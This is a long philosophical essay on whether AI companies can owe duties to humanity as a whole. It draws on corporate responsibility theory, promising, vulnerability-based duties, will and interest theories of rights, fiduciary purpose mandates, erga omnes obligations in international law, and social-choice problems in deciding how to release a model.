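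The two sides differ more in practice when something terrible happens and no individual did much wrong. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts found nobody liable to a degree that matched the disaster. List does not infer from this that the company must have been responsible. When a freak movement of pedestrians causes a stampede, perhaps nobody is to blame, and an individualist may say the same of the ferry. List treats the cases differently because a company can have the judgement, information and control that responsibility requires, whereas a chance crowd has none.

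Individualists also fear that blaming the company excuses its staff. *The Search for Accountability in Corporate Criminal Law* (2026) argues that holding a firm liable is not enough unless the people responsible also face liability. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), who compare the responsibility of companies with that of AI systems, stress that a company is made up of human agents. List compares a company's members to the parts of a brain, which contribute to a person's actions but are not the agents of them. This comparison doesn't remove the worry, because staff are agents, and a part of the brain that was an agent and knowingly helped someone rob a bank would deserve some of the blame. But List doesn't treat responsibility as a fixed quantity for the company and its staff to divide. He holds that managers who carry out a decision, directors who authorise it and founders who designed the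 organisation may all be responsible alongside the company.

Most of this dispute is about blame, which concerns what has already happened, while duties concern what to do next. Collins warns against assuming that whatever can have duties can also be blamed, or the reverse. The disagreement makes less difference to duties. An individualist will say that B should vote honestly and then help to carry out the delay. Collins also thinks that when an organisation has a duty, each member has a duty to use her role to help fulfil it.

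Collins and an individualist would give different accounts of what happens when all three directors retire. On Collins's view, the company keeps its duty. An individualist has to say that each new director took on a duty by accepting a seat on the board. Collins's explanation is simpler, particularly for a promise that may outlast everyone who voted for it, but neither explanation requires the directors to agree about ends. It also matters little whether the organisation makes a profit, since Pettit, in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, applies his argument to corporate bodies in general. His argument would cover OpenAI's nonprofit as well as the company beneath it.

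### Why humanity cannot have duties of its own

Humanity has no board to reconcile its members' views. A poll might find that a country's population wants lower taxes and more spending on defence and everything else. A journalist could accuse a party with that programme of incoherence, but, as Pettit points out, it would make no sense to accuse the population of it. Each respondent may have had a consistent view, and nobody had undertaken to make the combined answers consistent.

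Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, distinguishes between what humanity can do and what it can have an obligation to do. Together, people can make the Earth uninhabitable, and they could probably halt global warming. But obligations exist to guide decisions, and humanity as a whole doesn't make any. If every person alive decided to halt global warming, that would be eight billion separate decisions, even if they had all persuaded one another or each had promised to act on condition that the others did, because each person would keep the final say over her own conduct. Collins therefore reads "humanity must act" as the claim that each individual should, under certain conditions, respond to what others do by taking steps towards the common result.

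The United Nations makes decisions, but its members are states, and Collins observes that it had no authority to require them to bring peace to Syria.

Virginia Held argued in a 1970 article that even a random collection of people can sometimes be responsible. If passengers in a subway carriage watch one man strangle another when together they could easily stop him, the passengers are to blame as a group. Sometimes the right course is less obvious, as when passers-by disagree about how to free a man from a collapsed building. Held thought that they might then be responsible for failing to organise themselves to decide. Schmid, who takes up her question, argues that practical knowledge of what the strangers should be doing together matters more than organisation.

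If Held and Schmid are right, Collins's rule is too strict for small groups. Their view is harder to extend to humanity, where disagreement does matter. Everyone in the carriage can see that somebody should pull the attacker away, and they are close enough to do it. The people of the world have no comparable knowledge of what they should do together about AI, and most of them will never meet.

None of this prevents others from having duties to humanity. A newborn baby can't decide anything and has no duties, but her parents owe her a great deal. Whether humanity is enough like a baby to be owed anything is a separate question. But because humanity can't decide anything, it can't accept a promise, waive it or agree to change its terms.

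### Where the duty might come from

A company that can owe duties to outsiders still needs a reason to owe one to humanity. A promise is the most obvious candidate, since OpenAI wrote its Charter voluntarily. In a passage quoted in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described promising as a way of voluntarily incurring obligations and giving rights to the people who receive the promise. Those people need not share the promiser's aims. An atheist carpenter who promises a mosque a set of bookshelves has to deliver them, even if he wants the mosque to close. In the same way, a commitment that a board adopts by two votes to one binds the company as much as a unanimous one.

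A promise covers only what the promisor undertook, and "benefits everyone" is vague. Most people have never heard of OpenAI's Charter, so it is doubtful that they have received a promise. The purpose clause in Anthropic's certificate looks even less like a promise than OpenAI's commitment to assist a careful rival does. Promises can also lapse, for instance when the promisee waives them or keeping them becomes impossible. Nor can a promise justify wronging somebody else, so a man who has promised money to a hospital may not steal it.

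Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, argued that philosophers had relied too heavily on voluntary commitments to explain responsibilities. People recognise strong responsibilities to their families, friends and compatriots, but have made commitments to only a limited number of people. He thought these responsibilities come from the other person's vulnerability. *The Vulnerability Principle* gives his principle in full: moral agents have special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people depend on them or are specially vulnerable to their choices. Goodin's article uses this principle to defend the welfare state, and *Protecting the Vulnerable* extends it to foreigners and future generations.

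This source of duty doesn't depend on shared ends either. The engineer who runs a dam has to think about the villagers downstream, whatever their politics. People need a rough agreement about what counts as harm, but few would dispute that drowning does. The duty is strongest towards those who depend on the engineer most, so a family living just below the dam has a greater claim than a farmer thirty miles away who would have time to leave. The duty weakens if people can protect themselves or if someone else is better placed to protect them. A government that could inspect frontier models competently and stop their release would take over part of the developers' responsibility, though the developers would still have to give the inspectors honest information.

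Taken literally, Goodin's principle covers too much. A small software firm may depend entirely on whether OpenAI launches a competing product, but that doesn't seem to oblige OpenAI to hold the product back. The principle needs an account of which interests count. For a group as varied as humanity, the safest candidates are basic interests that nearly everyone shares, such as staying alive. The principle is also easy to abuse. A company may say that it must become more powerful to protect people, but a duty to look after those who already depend on it gives it no reason to make more people dependent.

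Often a company not only has power over people at risk but also helped to put them at risk. The ferry's passengers were in danger because the operator ran its ships carelessly. Similarly, if criminals use a new AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the model's developer has helped to create the danger. Anyone who exposes others to a risk should take reasonable care, warn them where possible and make good the damage. Drivers owe these duties to pedestrians even though they share no common purpose.

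The duty extends to everyone the risk affects and is strongest towards people who neither agreed to the risk nor gain from it. Some risks are too small to matter. Others are acceptable because people impose much the same risk on one another, as drivers do. A frontier AI developer can't rely much on that defence, because most people its models might harm will never build anything that could harm the developer in return.

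Director B's point about the careless rival is a more serious defence. If another company would release an equally dangerous model next week, a delay might prevent very little harm. But B's company may still be responsible for what its own model does. List discusses a similar problem in voting, where no single supporter makes the difference when a motion passes by a wide margin, yet it would be strange to say that none of them was responsible. He suggests a looser test, on which a contribution counts if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the result. By this test, a company can share responsibility for a dangerous race even if the others would have raced without it. The rival's plans may still affect what the company should do, for instance by making it more urgent to share safety research or ask governments to step in.

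Natural duties, which Sandel distinguished from obligations of solidarity, don't depend on anything a company has said or done. Goodin calls them general duties in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, and duties of rescue are the clearest example. If a developer's staff found a flaw in the software that runs power stations, they should tell the operators, even if the company had made no promises and had nothing to do with the flaw. General duties of justice, such as not undermining fair courts and elections, don't require shared ends either, since opponents in an election both need an honest count.

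These duties are owed to everyone, as OpenAI's sentence about humanity requires, but they are limited in what they demand, and they apply as much to a brewery as to an AI company. A duty of rescue can also give way when the sacrifice is too great. A person may refuse to spend her whole life rescuing strangers. A company has less of an excuse if List is right that organisations have no experiences and matter only because of what they do for people. Bankruptcy is not as grave as a person's death, but employees lose their jobs and savers lose their money, and those losses count.

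Power, risk and general duties restrict what an AI company may do and sometimes require it to help, but they don't make the good of humanity its primary concern. A company that harmed nobody, protected those who depended on it and helped in emergencies could spend the rest of its time making money for its shareholders. If OpenAI has to put humanity first in everything it does, that is probably because it said it would.

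### Taking back a promise made to everyone

Someone who makes a promise can't release themselves from it, though the person they promised can. If people could cancel a debt just by announcing it, they would never really have been in debt. A board therefore can't end a promise to outsiders by passing a resolution, even unanimously, though it can abandon an internal policy that way.

When a company makes a promise to everyone, nobody can release it from that promise. A woman in Lagos can waive her own claim but not her neighbour's, and humanity can't hold a vote. The company therefore seems to be bound for ever, which is hard to believe, because a few lines on a website would then bind it more tightly than a contract its lawyers had spent months negotiating, which the parties can agree to end.

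Courts have dealt with smaller cases of this kind. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. When Louisa Carlill did, the company argued that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. In 1892 the English Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay, because it had made an offer to the world and a contract with those who acted on it. In *Shuey v. United States* (1875), the American Supreme Court held that the government could withdraw a public reward by announcing the withdrawal in the same way as the offer. The man who claimed the reward lost even though he had not heard of the withdrawal.

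Those cases concerned money for a specific act, so they are only a rough guide to a moral commitment with no end date. They do suggest a reasonable middle position, which is that a company may withdraw a promise made to everyone if it does so openly, gives good notice, and compensates people who relied on it. These might include a researcher who accepted a lower salary or a donor who gave money because of the promise. A legislator who put off regulating the company is harder to compensate, and may reasonably respond by regulating it. The company could avoid much of the difficulty by stating in the original promise how it may change the terms.

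Advance notice matters most for promises that become hard to keep. OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with a careful rival is valuable because it would apply just when OpenAI most wanted to carry on. If the board withdrew the commitment a week after such a rival appeared, it would be breaking its promise. Withdrawing it years earlier, and publicly explaining why, would be easier to defend because other developers and governments could still change their plans.

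Even when an organisation withdraws a promise fairly, it ends only the duties that the promise added. A company might free itself from having to assist a competitor, since its power or the risks it creates probably would not require that much on their own. It would still have to take care with a dangerous model, because withdrawing the promise would not reduce the danger to the people the model could harm.

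## Whether humanity can be the party to whom a duty is owed

If parents can owe duties to a newborn baby, perhaps a company can owe them to humanity. That depends on what makes a duty owed to someone, which legal philosophers have debated for more than a century.

### Claims, control and interests

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things, and he wanted to keep it for what philosophers now call a claim. If a landowner has a claim that her neighbour stay off her land, then the neighbour has a duty to her to stay off it. Gilbert discusses this as Hohfeld's "equivalence" in *Rights and Demands*, because the claim and the duty are the same relation described from each party's side. So if OpenAI owes a duty to humanity, humanity has a claim against OpenAI. An heir who ought not to burn a medieval manuscript has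 a different kind of duty, because the manuscript has no claim against her.

Hohfeld didn't explain what makes a duty owed to one person rather than another. Suppose Ada pays a gardener to mow her father's lawn. Her father gets the tidy lawn, but it isn't obvious whether the gardener owes the mowing to him or to Ada.

H. L. A. Hart would have said that the gardener owes his duty to Ada, because she controls it. She can cancel the job or insist on it, and if the gardener never turns up, she can demand her money back or let the matter drop. This is the will theory of rights. *Two Theories of Rights* (Wenar, 2020) quotes Hart's description of a right-holder as "a small scale sovereign" over someone else's duty. On this theory, the law against burglary does not create a duty to householders in the full sense, since no householder can exempt a burglar from it. Babies are a harder case, because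 they can't exercise that control. Hart's answer was that a representative exercises the baby's powers for her, as a guardian does when he sues on her behalf.

Humanity has no guardian. A court can appoint one for a baby because the state has authority over both the guardian and the baby, but no court has that authority over the species. If a company appointed itself as humanity's guardian, it would control the same duty it owed. A small exception is the 1982 treaty that vests the minerals of the deep seabed in mankind as a whole and names the International Seabed Authority to act on its behalf. Individual people fit the will theory better than humanity does, because each adult could in principle control a duty that a company owed to her, although OpenAI's Charter gives her no means of doing so.

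The rival account is the interest theory. In the version Joseph Raz defended in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to a duty. On this view, babies have rights without a guardian's help. But the theory may give rights to too many people, such as the café owner who would have sold the gardener his lunch. In *Rights, Harming and Wronging*, Kurki rebuilds the theory around a test meant to prevent this. A party holds the right only if a breach would bring about something typically bad for that party. Kurki thinks the interest theory also explains more simply why someone who injures a child owes compensation.

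A person's interest in staying alive is plainly a good enough reason to forbid a company to release a model that would help someone start a plague. Her interest in having the benefits of AGI spread widely is a weaker reason, since it is hard to believe that one person's share of general prosperity could oblige a company to reorganise itself. Raz thought a group could have a collective right to a public good if its members' interests together justified the duty, even though no single member's interest was enough. His main example was national self-determination. Humanity might have a collective right to a stable climate on the same basis, and its members wouldn't need to agree on how to use it.

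A duty to humanity would require some agreement about what is good for people. A monk and a biotechnology investor may well disagree about whether a drug that doubled the human lifespan would be a benefit, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether the plague is harmful.

Gilbert's own theory is stricter than either of these. She holds that a person has the standing to demand an action, as something owed to her, only if she and the other party have jointly committed themselves, for instance by making an agreement. If she is right, hardly anyone could demand anything of OpenAI on the basis of its Charter. This seems too strict, at least for serious dangers, because a pedestrian doesn't need a prior agreement with a driver to demand that he brake.

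### Three things "owed to humanity" could mean

A company might owe its duty to each person separately or to humankind as a single body, or it might have a duty that concerns everyone but is owed to no one. Suppose an AI company has committed not to release any model that could help attackers shut down hospitals. It releases one anyway, and attackers shut down a hospital in Manila for a week.

| The company owes the duty to | Whom does the breach wrong? | Who may complain? | Who may waive the duty? |
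|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | The patients, and perhaps everyone the company put at risk | Each of them, on her own account | Each person, for herself only |
| Humankind as a body | Humankind, including people nowhere near Manila | Someone with authority to speak for humankind | Humankind, if it could decide |
| No one, though it concerns everyone | Nobody, as far as this duty goes | Whoever the law or the founding document appoints | No beneficiary, only whoever has power to change the rule |

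The patients will prefer to be owed the duty individually, because each then has a complaint that no benefit to other people cancels. But a company can't release a model to everyone except the attackers of one hospital. If each of eight billion people has a separate claim and must agree before the company takes any risk, any one of them can veto everything it does. So the company probably owes each person reasonable care, since it can't owe them a guarantee of safety.

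A promise to benefit humanity is also hard to treat as a claim held by each person. A translation model may help Filipino nurses find work abroad while putting Polish translators out of a job. If the company behind the model owed each person a benefit, it would breach its duty to someone whatever it did. It can more easily owe everyone protection from a few grave harms, since protecting one person from a plague doesn't usually expose another to one.

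Read literally, OpenAI's sentence is about humankind as a body. This would matter if humankind could suffer a wrong separate from the wrongs to individual people. Perhaps it could, for example if someone destroyed every record of human history without hurting anybody. For most purposes, though, people would be worse off if companies owed their duties to humankind as a whole. The patients in Manila would need a spokesman for humankind to make their complaint, and nobody can appoint one. The company might also reply that its model had prevented more deaths in São Paulo than it had caused in Manila, so humankind was better off overall.

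Many legal duties are owed to no one, though such a duty sounds like the weakest of the three. A factory owner who fails to file his safety returns may have wronged nobody in particular, but an inspector can still fine him. No one, however, is entitled to an apology from him or able to forgive him. Even if the AI company has a duty of this kind, the patients in Manila can also hold it to its ordinary duty of care, because a company can have several duties concerning the same hospital.

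The most defensible version of a duty to humanity is probably a mixture. Each person has a claim that the company not carelessly expose her to death or subjection, while the rest of the duty, including any duty to spread benefits, concerns everyone but is owed to no one. None of the three versions requires people to share a purpose. Only a duty to humankind as a body requires them to have a way of deciding things together, if humankind is ever to complain of a breach or waive the duty.

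### People who do not exist yet

Anthropic's certificate refers to the long term benefit of humanity, and "humanity" here presumably includes people not yet born. They can't control anybody's duty, which is a difficulty for the will theory, but they will have interests. Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where a child cuts herself on it a hundred years later. The fact that she hadn't been born yet would not be a good excuse for leaving it there.

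Parfit also raised a more serious problem, known as the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations they affect who exists. Suppose a company rushes to build AGI, and as a result the people of 2150 live under a harsh dictatorship, though their lives are still worth living. Had the company been more careful, other people would have been born instead. The rush hasn't made anyone in 2150 worse off than they would otherwise have been, so it is unclear whom the company has wronged.

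Rahul Kumar has developed one reply, that you can wrong someone without leaving her worse off. Whoever is alive in 2150 has a claim not to live under a dictator, and the company ignored that claim, which it could do without knowing who that person would be. Kurki's test might help here too, because it depends on whether an event is typically bad for the person who undergoes it, and living under a dictatorship typically is.

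That reply doesn't cover extinction. If an AI system killed everyone, the eight billion people alive now would have very strong claims, but later generations would never exist, and people who never exist have no claims. So anyone who thinks the loss of all later generations makes extinction much worse can't explain the extra badness as a wrong to those generations. They have to explain it by a duty owed to no one, or by a purpose.

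### Serving a purpose instead of a person

Fiduciaries often look after things for people they can't name. In *Fiduciary Governance*, Miller and Gold (2015) argue that most theories of fiduciary law overlook this because they assume a duty must be owed to a person.

Miller and Gold start with the usual arrangement, which they call a service mandate. A lawyer without a client has no such mandate. A man can leave money in trust for his nephews, but the trust fails if no one can work out from its terms who the beneficiaries are, and it ends if they all die or refuse the money. Humanity as a whole fits badly into this strict sense of a beneficiary, which is someone whom the parties can identify in advance and who has rights of her own to protect her interest.

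Under a governance mandate, the fiduciary serves an abstract purpose. A lawyer can define the fiduciary's powers and their purpose without naming a beneficiary. Miller and Gold's main private example is the charitable purpose trust, and their public example is the corporation that a government sets up for a public purpose. Ten days after the United States entered the First World War, it created the Merchant Fleet Corporation to buy, build and run merchant ships. Such a body works for the benefit of the public, which in their words means "everyone in general, but no one in particular". A citizen who thought it had bought the wrong ships could complain to the government, but she couldn't sue the directors for her share of the benefit. The American government dissolved many of its wartime corporations soon after the two world wars, when their purposes had ended but the public still existed.

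A governance mandate attaches to an office, so it can outlast everyone who holds it. Its holders answer to institutions, such as a regulator, and not to a beneficiary with a claim. Miller and Gold add a point that matters a good deal for AI companies, which is that when a founder sets up a mandate to benefit some group, the fiduciary gets no authority to make decisions for the group's members. If the fiduciary represents anyone, it is the founder.

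On this theory, Anthropic's directors could have the benefit of humanity as their purpose without humanity appointing them, instructing them or even having heard of them, so the missing guardian is no longer a problem. But the directors then have no right to say that they speak for humanity, because they are carrying out their founders' idea of what would be good for it.

Loyalty to a purpose is mostly a matter of what someone does with their power and why, though it may seem odd to be loyal to something that can't feel betrayed. Until 2006 the American government had a Rural Telephone Bank, which lent money to companies that would connect remote areas. A director who approved a loan because the borrower was his brother-in-law would have been disloyal, even if the farmers got their telephones. If he had approved an honest loan to a firm that then went bankrupt, he would only have been unlucky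 or unwise. Loyalty would also have required him to notice whether the loans were connecting anybody and, if he lost interest in telephones, not to redirect the money to a better cause such as rural hospitals.

The duty is still owed to people rather than to the purpose. *The Morality of Fiduciary Law* (Miller, 2021) takes the law's object to be the interests of persons, both individual and shared. The telephones were for people, and the director uses the purpose to decide what to do for them when he can't consult them all.

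Miller and Gold say that the purpose must be lawful, within the authority of those who set it, and "tolerably clear". Connecting remote farms to the telephone network easily qualifies, but the long-term benefit of humanity is much more doubtful. Suppose one director believes that people will benefit most from new medicines and wants to release a powerful model this year, while another believes they will benefit most from avoiding a catastrophe and wants to wait. Neither has a personal stake in the answer and both are loyal to the purpose, but that loyalty doesn't help them choose.

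So Miller and Gold's theory solves the problem of who the beneficiary is, but much of the disagreement about what humanity wants becomes disagreement about how to read a clause in a certificate. This is still progress, because a clause has a date, an author and a known procedure for amending it, and a board can build up a record of how it has applied the clause. Some readings are also plainly wrong, such as one that allowed the chief executive to spend the company's money on personal luxuries. But the people who must obey the clause usually also write it, and they may prefer vague wording.

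Under the theory, a governance mandate also gives the patients in Manila no claim. If the company owes them anything, it must be for another reason, such as the risk it created.

### Duties that states owe to everyone

International lawyers have had to deal with duties to everybody without deciding what humanity is. They began with a commercial dispute. Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Catalonia, had gone bankrupt in Spain, and Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. In 1970 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that Belgium had no standing because any wrong was to the company, which was Canadian.

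The Court distinguished what a state owes to another state from what it owes to the international community as a whole. It put the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination in the second group, and said that all states have a legal interest in protecting the rights involved. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all".

The remark didn't help Belgium or, for a long time, anyone else. Chen (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, finds that the Court first connected such obligations with standing in 2012. Belgium was again the applicant, demanding that Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture. The Court held that each party to the Convention against Torture owes its duties under it to every other party, and that any of them can therefore bring a claim. Obligations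 of this narrower kind are called *erga omnes partes*, "towards all the parties".

In 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 of them had fled to Bangladesh from a campaign of massacre, rape and arson by Myanmar's security forces. None of the victims was Gambian. Myanmar argued that only an injured state could sue, and that Bangladesh was the natural one to do so. But Bangladesh had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation to the article on jurisdiction, and Myanmar said this barred every other state too. The International Court of Justice (2022) disagreed. It held that all parties to the Convention have a common interest in preventing and punishing genocide, so any of them may sue, whatever the victims' nationality. If a special interest were required, it reasoned, in many situations no state could bring a claim,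 because the victims of genocide are often the responsible state's own people.

The Gambia argued that even if Bangladesh had waived its own rights, it could not have waived The Gambia's. Waiver works the same way when a company owes something to each person separately.

In its final judgment on 19 November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, the first such finding against any state, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). It ordered Myanmar to let the Rohingya return safely and to compensate them where it can't restore what they lost. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), the Court had never before ordered reparation for victims at the request of a state that was not itself injured. International lawyers had drafted a rule in 2001 that allowed this, but hardly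 any state had tried to use it. The Court refused The Gambia's request that it order citizenship for all Rohingya, which it considered beyond the scope of what was appropriate.

The Rohingya could not bring the genocide case against Myanmar themselves, because only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice. Some of their campaigners attended, and the judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), lists them as members of The Gambia's delegation. A will theorist will probably say that the claim belonged to The Gambia, which could press it or drop it. An interest theorist will say that it belonged to the Rohingya, whose lives were at stake. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) describes the remedies as being for the benefit of both the group and its individual members. The judges could order these remedies without deciding between the two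 theories.

This seems to support the view that people can owe duties to everyone without shared ends. The parties to the Genocide Convention share a prohibition and some duties to uphold it. Myanmar joined in 1956 and The Gambia in 1978, and neither had to adopt the other's religion, economic policy or idea of a good society. In Nardin's terms, they belong to a practical association with an unusually serious rule. A sceptic could object that in 1951 the Court said the parties have no interests of their own but "one and all, a common interest" in the treaty's high purposes, and traced those purposes to the parties' common will, which sounds a lot like an enterprise. The sceptic is right that the rule needed agreement, but the parties had to agree only on the rule and on who decides disputes about it, which is easier than agreeing on the purpose of life.

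Climate change is a harder test, because countries disagree bitterly about who should cut emissions and who should pay. In July 2025 the Court nevertheless advised that states' duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gases are obligations *erga omnes*, because all states have a common interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Chen notes that this was the first time the Court had expressly confirmed that any state may invoke another's responsibility for breaching such a duty under customary law, which doesn't depend on signing a treaty. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* explains that a state that has suffered no injury can ask for the breach to stop and for guarantees against repetition, but can't claim reparation for itself. Some lawyers find this approach too loose. Xiao Mao, whom Chen quotes, warned after the 2022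 ruling that inferring standing from a common interest "risks subjectivity and over-breadth".

The General Assembly also asked the Court about "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations" (United Nations, 2025). But the standing the Court described belongs to states. Someone born in Tuvalu in 2060 will depend on a government to make her case, and Tuvalu may no longer have one.

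These rulings don't bind companies. OpenAI can't join the Genocide Convention, and nobody can sue it at the International Court of Justice. A state may have to regulate companies to meet its own obligations, and under the climate opinion it can be responsible for failing to limit private emitters. But any duty on the company then comes from national law, and the legislature decides what form it takes.

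Even when states owe the duty, enforcement is weak. The climate opinion is only advisory. The judgment against Myanmar is binding, but if Myanmar ignores it, The Gambia's legal recourse is the UN Security Council, which, as Human Rights Watch points out, has never used its power to enforce the Court's judgments. The Arakan Army, a rebel force that was not a party to the case, now controls most of the state to which the Rohingya would return. Still, Myanmar's duty was set out in a text, with a list of parties who could complain and a court to hear them, whereas OpenAI's Charter has a text but no such list or court.

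### The humanity in "crimes against humanity"

The best-known example of lawyers treating humanity as an injured party is the charge of crimes against humanity. The Allies used it against Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, and it covers murder, enslavement, deportation and similar acts when committed as part of a large attack on civilians. In *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* (2004), the American legal philosopher David Luban pointed out that "humanity" here can mean either humankind, the set of all people, or humanness, the quality of being human. He thought these crimes offend against both.

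Luban thinks the relevant part of being human is that we are political animals. People can't live well alone, so they have to live in organised groups, and those groups can turn on them. A crime against humanity is the extreme case, in which a state or something like it uses its organisation to destroy people because of the group they belong to. On his view, the crime concerns even people on the other side of the world, because everyone has to live under some political organisation and nobody can be certain that hers will never turn on her.

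Luban's account of humankind doesn't require people to share a purpose. A Bolivian miner and a Danish banker have the same interest in suppressing crimes against humanity because they are exposed to the same kind of danger, not because they belong to a world community. This is a good model for the protective part of a duty to humanity. If a few companies or governments could use advanced AI to put everyone else permanently in their power, the miner and the banker would have much the same reason to object. The model is less useful for the promise of benefits, because a shared danger doesn't determine how to divide the profits from AGI.

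Because humankind has no government, Luban concluded that the authority to punish these crimes falls to anyone who can give the accused a fair trial. He emphasised the fair trial because he knew that his conclusion sounds like licensing vigilantes. The argument offers little support to a company that wants to act in humanity's name, since it only allows people to try the perpetrators of terrible crimes that have already happened, under standards of evidence and procedure that others can check.

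## What the general interest requires when people disagree about ends

A Bolivian miner and a Danish banker both have reason to fear anyone who could use AI to rule them forever. They may disagree about almost everything else an AI company could do, but the company still has to act. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to work out what the general interest requires without first settling what people should live for. All of them fail in some way, and applying them to a single case makes the failures easier to see.

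Suppose an AI company has finished a powerful model. It could publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run and alter it (open release). It could let people use the model only through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse (restricted release). Or it could shelve the model (no release). Suppose also that the public consists of three equally sized groups.

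| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Open release | Restricted release | No release |
| Group 2 | Restricted release | No release | Open release |
| Group 3 | No release | Open release | Restricted release |

All three groups hold plausible positions. Group 1 wants as many people as possible to build things with the model. Group 2 wants the benefits but fears what criminals would do with the weights. Group 3 would prefer the company to shelve the model, but if anyone is going to use it, they would rather everyone had it than one company controlled it.

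### Counting votes and adding up welfare

Majority votes between pairs of options would not settle the matter. Groups 1 and 3 prefer open release to restricted release, Groups 1 and 2 prefer restricted release to no release, and Groups 2 and 3 prefer no release to open release. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one, which makes the majority preferences cyclical. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They are related to the discursive dilemma, except that people here are ranking options instead of judging connected questions.

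Whoever sets the order of the votes can then pick the winner, because the option saved for the last round always wins. If the public first chooses between open and restricted release and then compares the winner with no release, the company does not release the model. If the public first chooses between restricted release and no release and then compares the winner with open release, the company publishes the weights.

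The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no more sophisticated rule solves the problem. He considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. He required the rule to follow any unanimous preference, and to rank any two options based only on how people rank those two. The only rules that meet both conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants.

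Many votes don't end in a cycle, so it is easy to exaggerate what Arrow proved. If Group 3 ranked restricted release second, because it thought some control was better than none, restricted release would beat both alternatives. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities don't cycle when people can place the options along one line and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Group 3 breaks this pattern because it prefers both extremes to restricted release, the middle option. Many people distrust companies that keep powerful AI to themselves and may rank the options as Group 3 does, so a board can't assume that the pattern holds.

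Arrow's rules also ignore how strongly people feel. John Harsanyi, another economist, proved in 1955 that strength of feeling can be used to rank options for society. He assumed that each person chooses consistently among gambles, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every person is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, which are numbers that measure how much a person prefers one thing to another.

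| | Open release | Restricted release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Sum if Group 3 counts double | 14 | 18 | 26 |

The company should choose restricted release if the groups have equal weight, but shelve the model if Group 3 counts double. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi thought people could find them by imagining that they had an equal chance of being anyone in society, but they would still have to compare what a devout farmer and an atheist engineer have at stake. Rawls's *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) calls conceptions of the good incommensurable in a political sense, because citizens have no agreed way of weighing them against one another when they argue about justice. Someone might manage the comparison in private, but couldn't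 expect the losers to accept it.

The sum also leaves out relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory that ranks outcomes from a wholly impartial standpoint may require a parent to harm her own child for a slightly better result overall. Such a theory could also require an AI company to abandon people its own model had endangered if the money would do slightly more good elsewhere.

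Harsanyi's result also depends on people agreeing about the odds. When they don't, even unanimity can mislead. In an example from the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, two men agree to fight a duel because each is sure he will win, and nobody would conclude that the duel is in their common interest. Similarly, two people's agreement that the company should release a model is a poor reason to release it if one wants the release because she thinks the model is safe and the other because he expects a small disaster that will frighten governments into regulating.

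### What nearly everyone needs

In *Political Argument* (1965), the British philosopher Brian Barry identified the public interest with the interests people share as members of the public. A burglar has an interest, as a burglar, in a lazy police force, but as a member of the public he wants the police to protect his own home. For Barry, a policy is in someone's interests if it gives him more opportunity to get what he wants, whatever that is, so people can have the same interest without having the same ends. But he also insisted that a policy is in someone's interests only in comparison with some alternative. The whole public may have an interest in having a police force rather than none, but still be divided over whether to pay for a bigger one.

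Thomas Hobbes had looked for something similar three centuries earlier. According to Rawls, Hobbes appealed to people's fear of death and their desire for a comfortable life because he saw no other common ground in a country split between sects and classes. Rawls thought a settlement based only on these motives was just a truce, but giving a duty some content requires less agreement than holding a country together.

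Basic common interests are interests that nearly everyone has whatever else they value, such as staying alive and not being subjected to arbitrary power. Suppose the company had a fourth option, a release almost certain to kill a large part of the world's population. Because of these interests, all three groups would rank it last. It would lose every vote three to nothing, and its total would be the lowest whatever positive weights the groups had. A duty to act in the general interest would therefore forbid this release, even though the groups disagree about the best option and majority voting still produces a cycle among the other three.

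A board that must not do something also has to take reasonable steps to find out whether it is about to do it. No board plans to kill people in large numbers, but the duty not to do so would still require a board to test the model before release, let the testers report bad news, and stop if the news was bad enough. Group 1 has as much reason as Group 3 to want those steps.

Rawls went further in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with his list of primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He supposed that people want these whatever else they want, so an official can compare people's shares without asking what they do with them. The list is less neutral than it looks, since a monk may have no use for an income. Amartya Sen objected that the same income does less for a disabled person, who may have to spend much of it on getting around.

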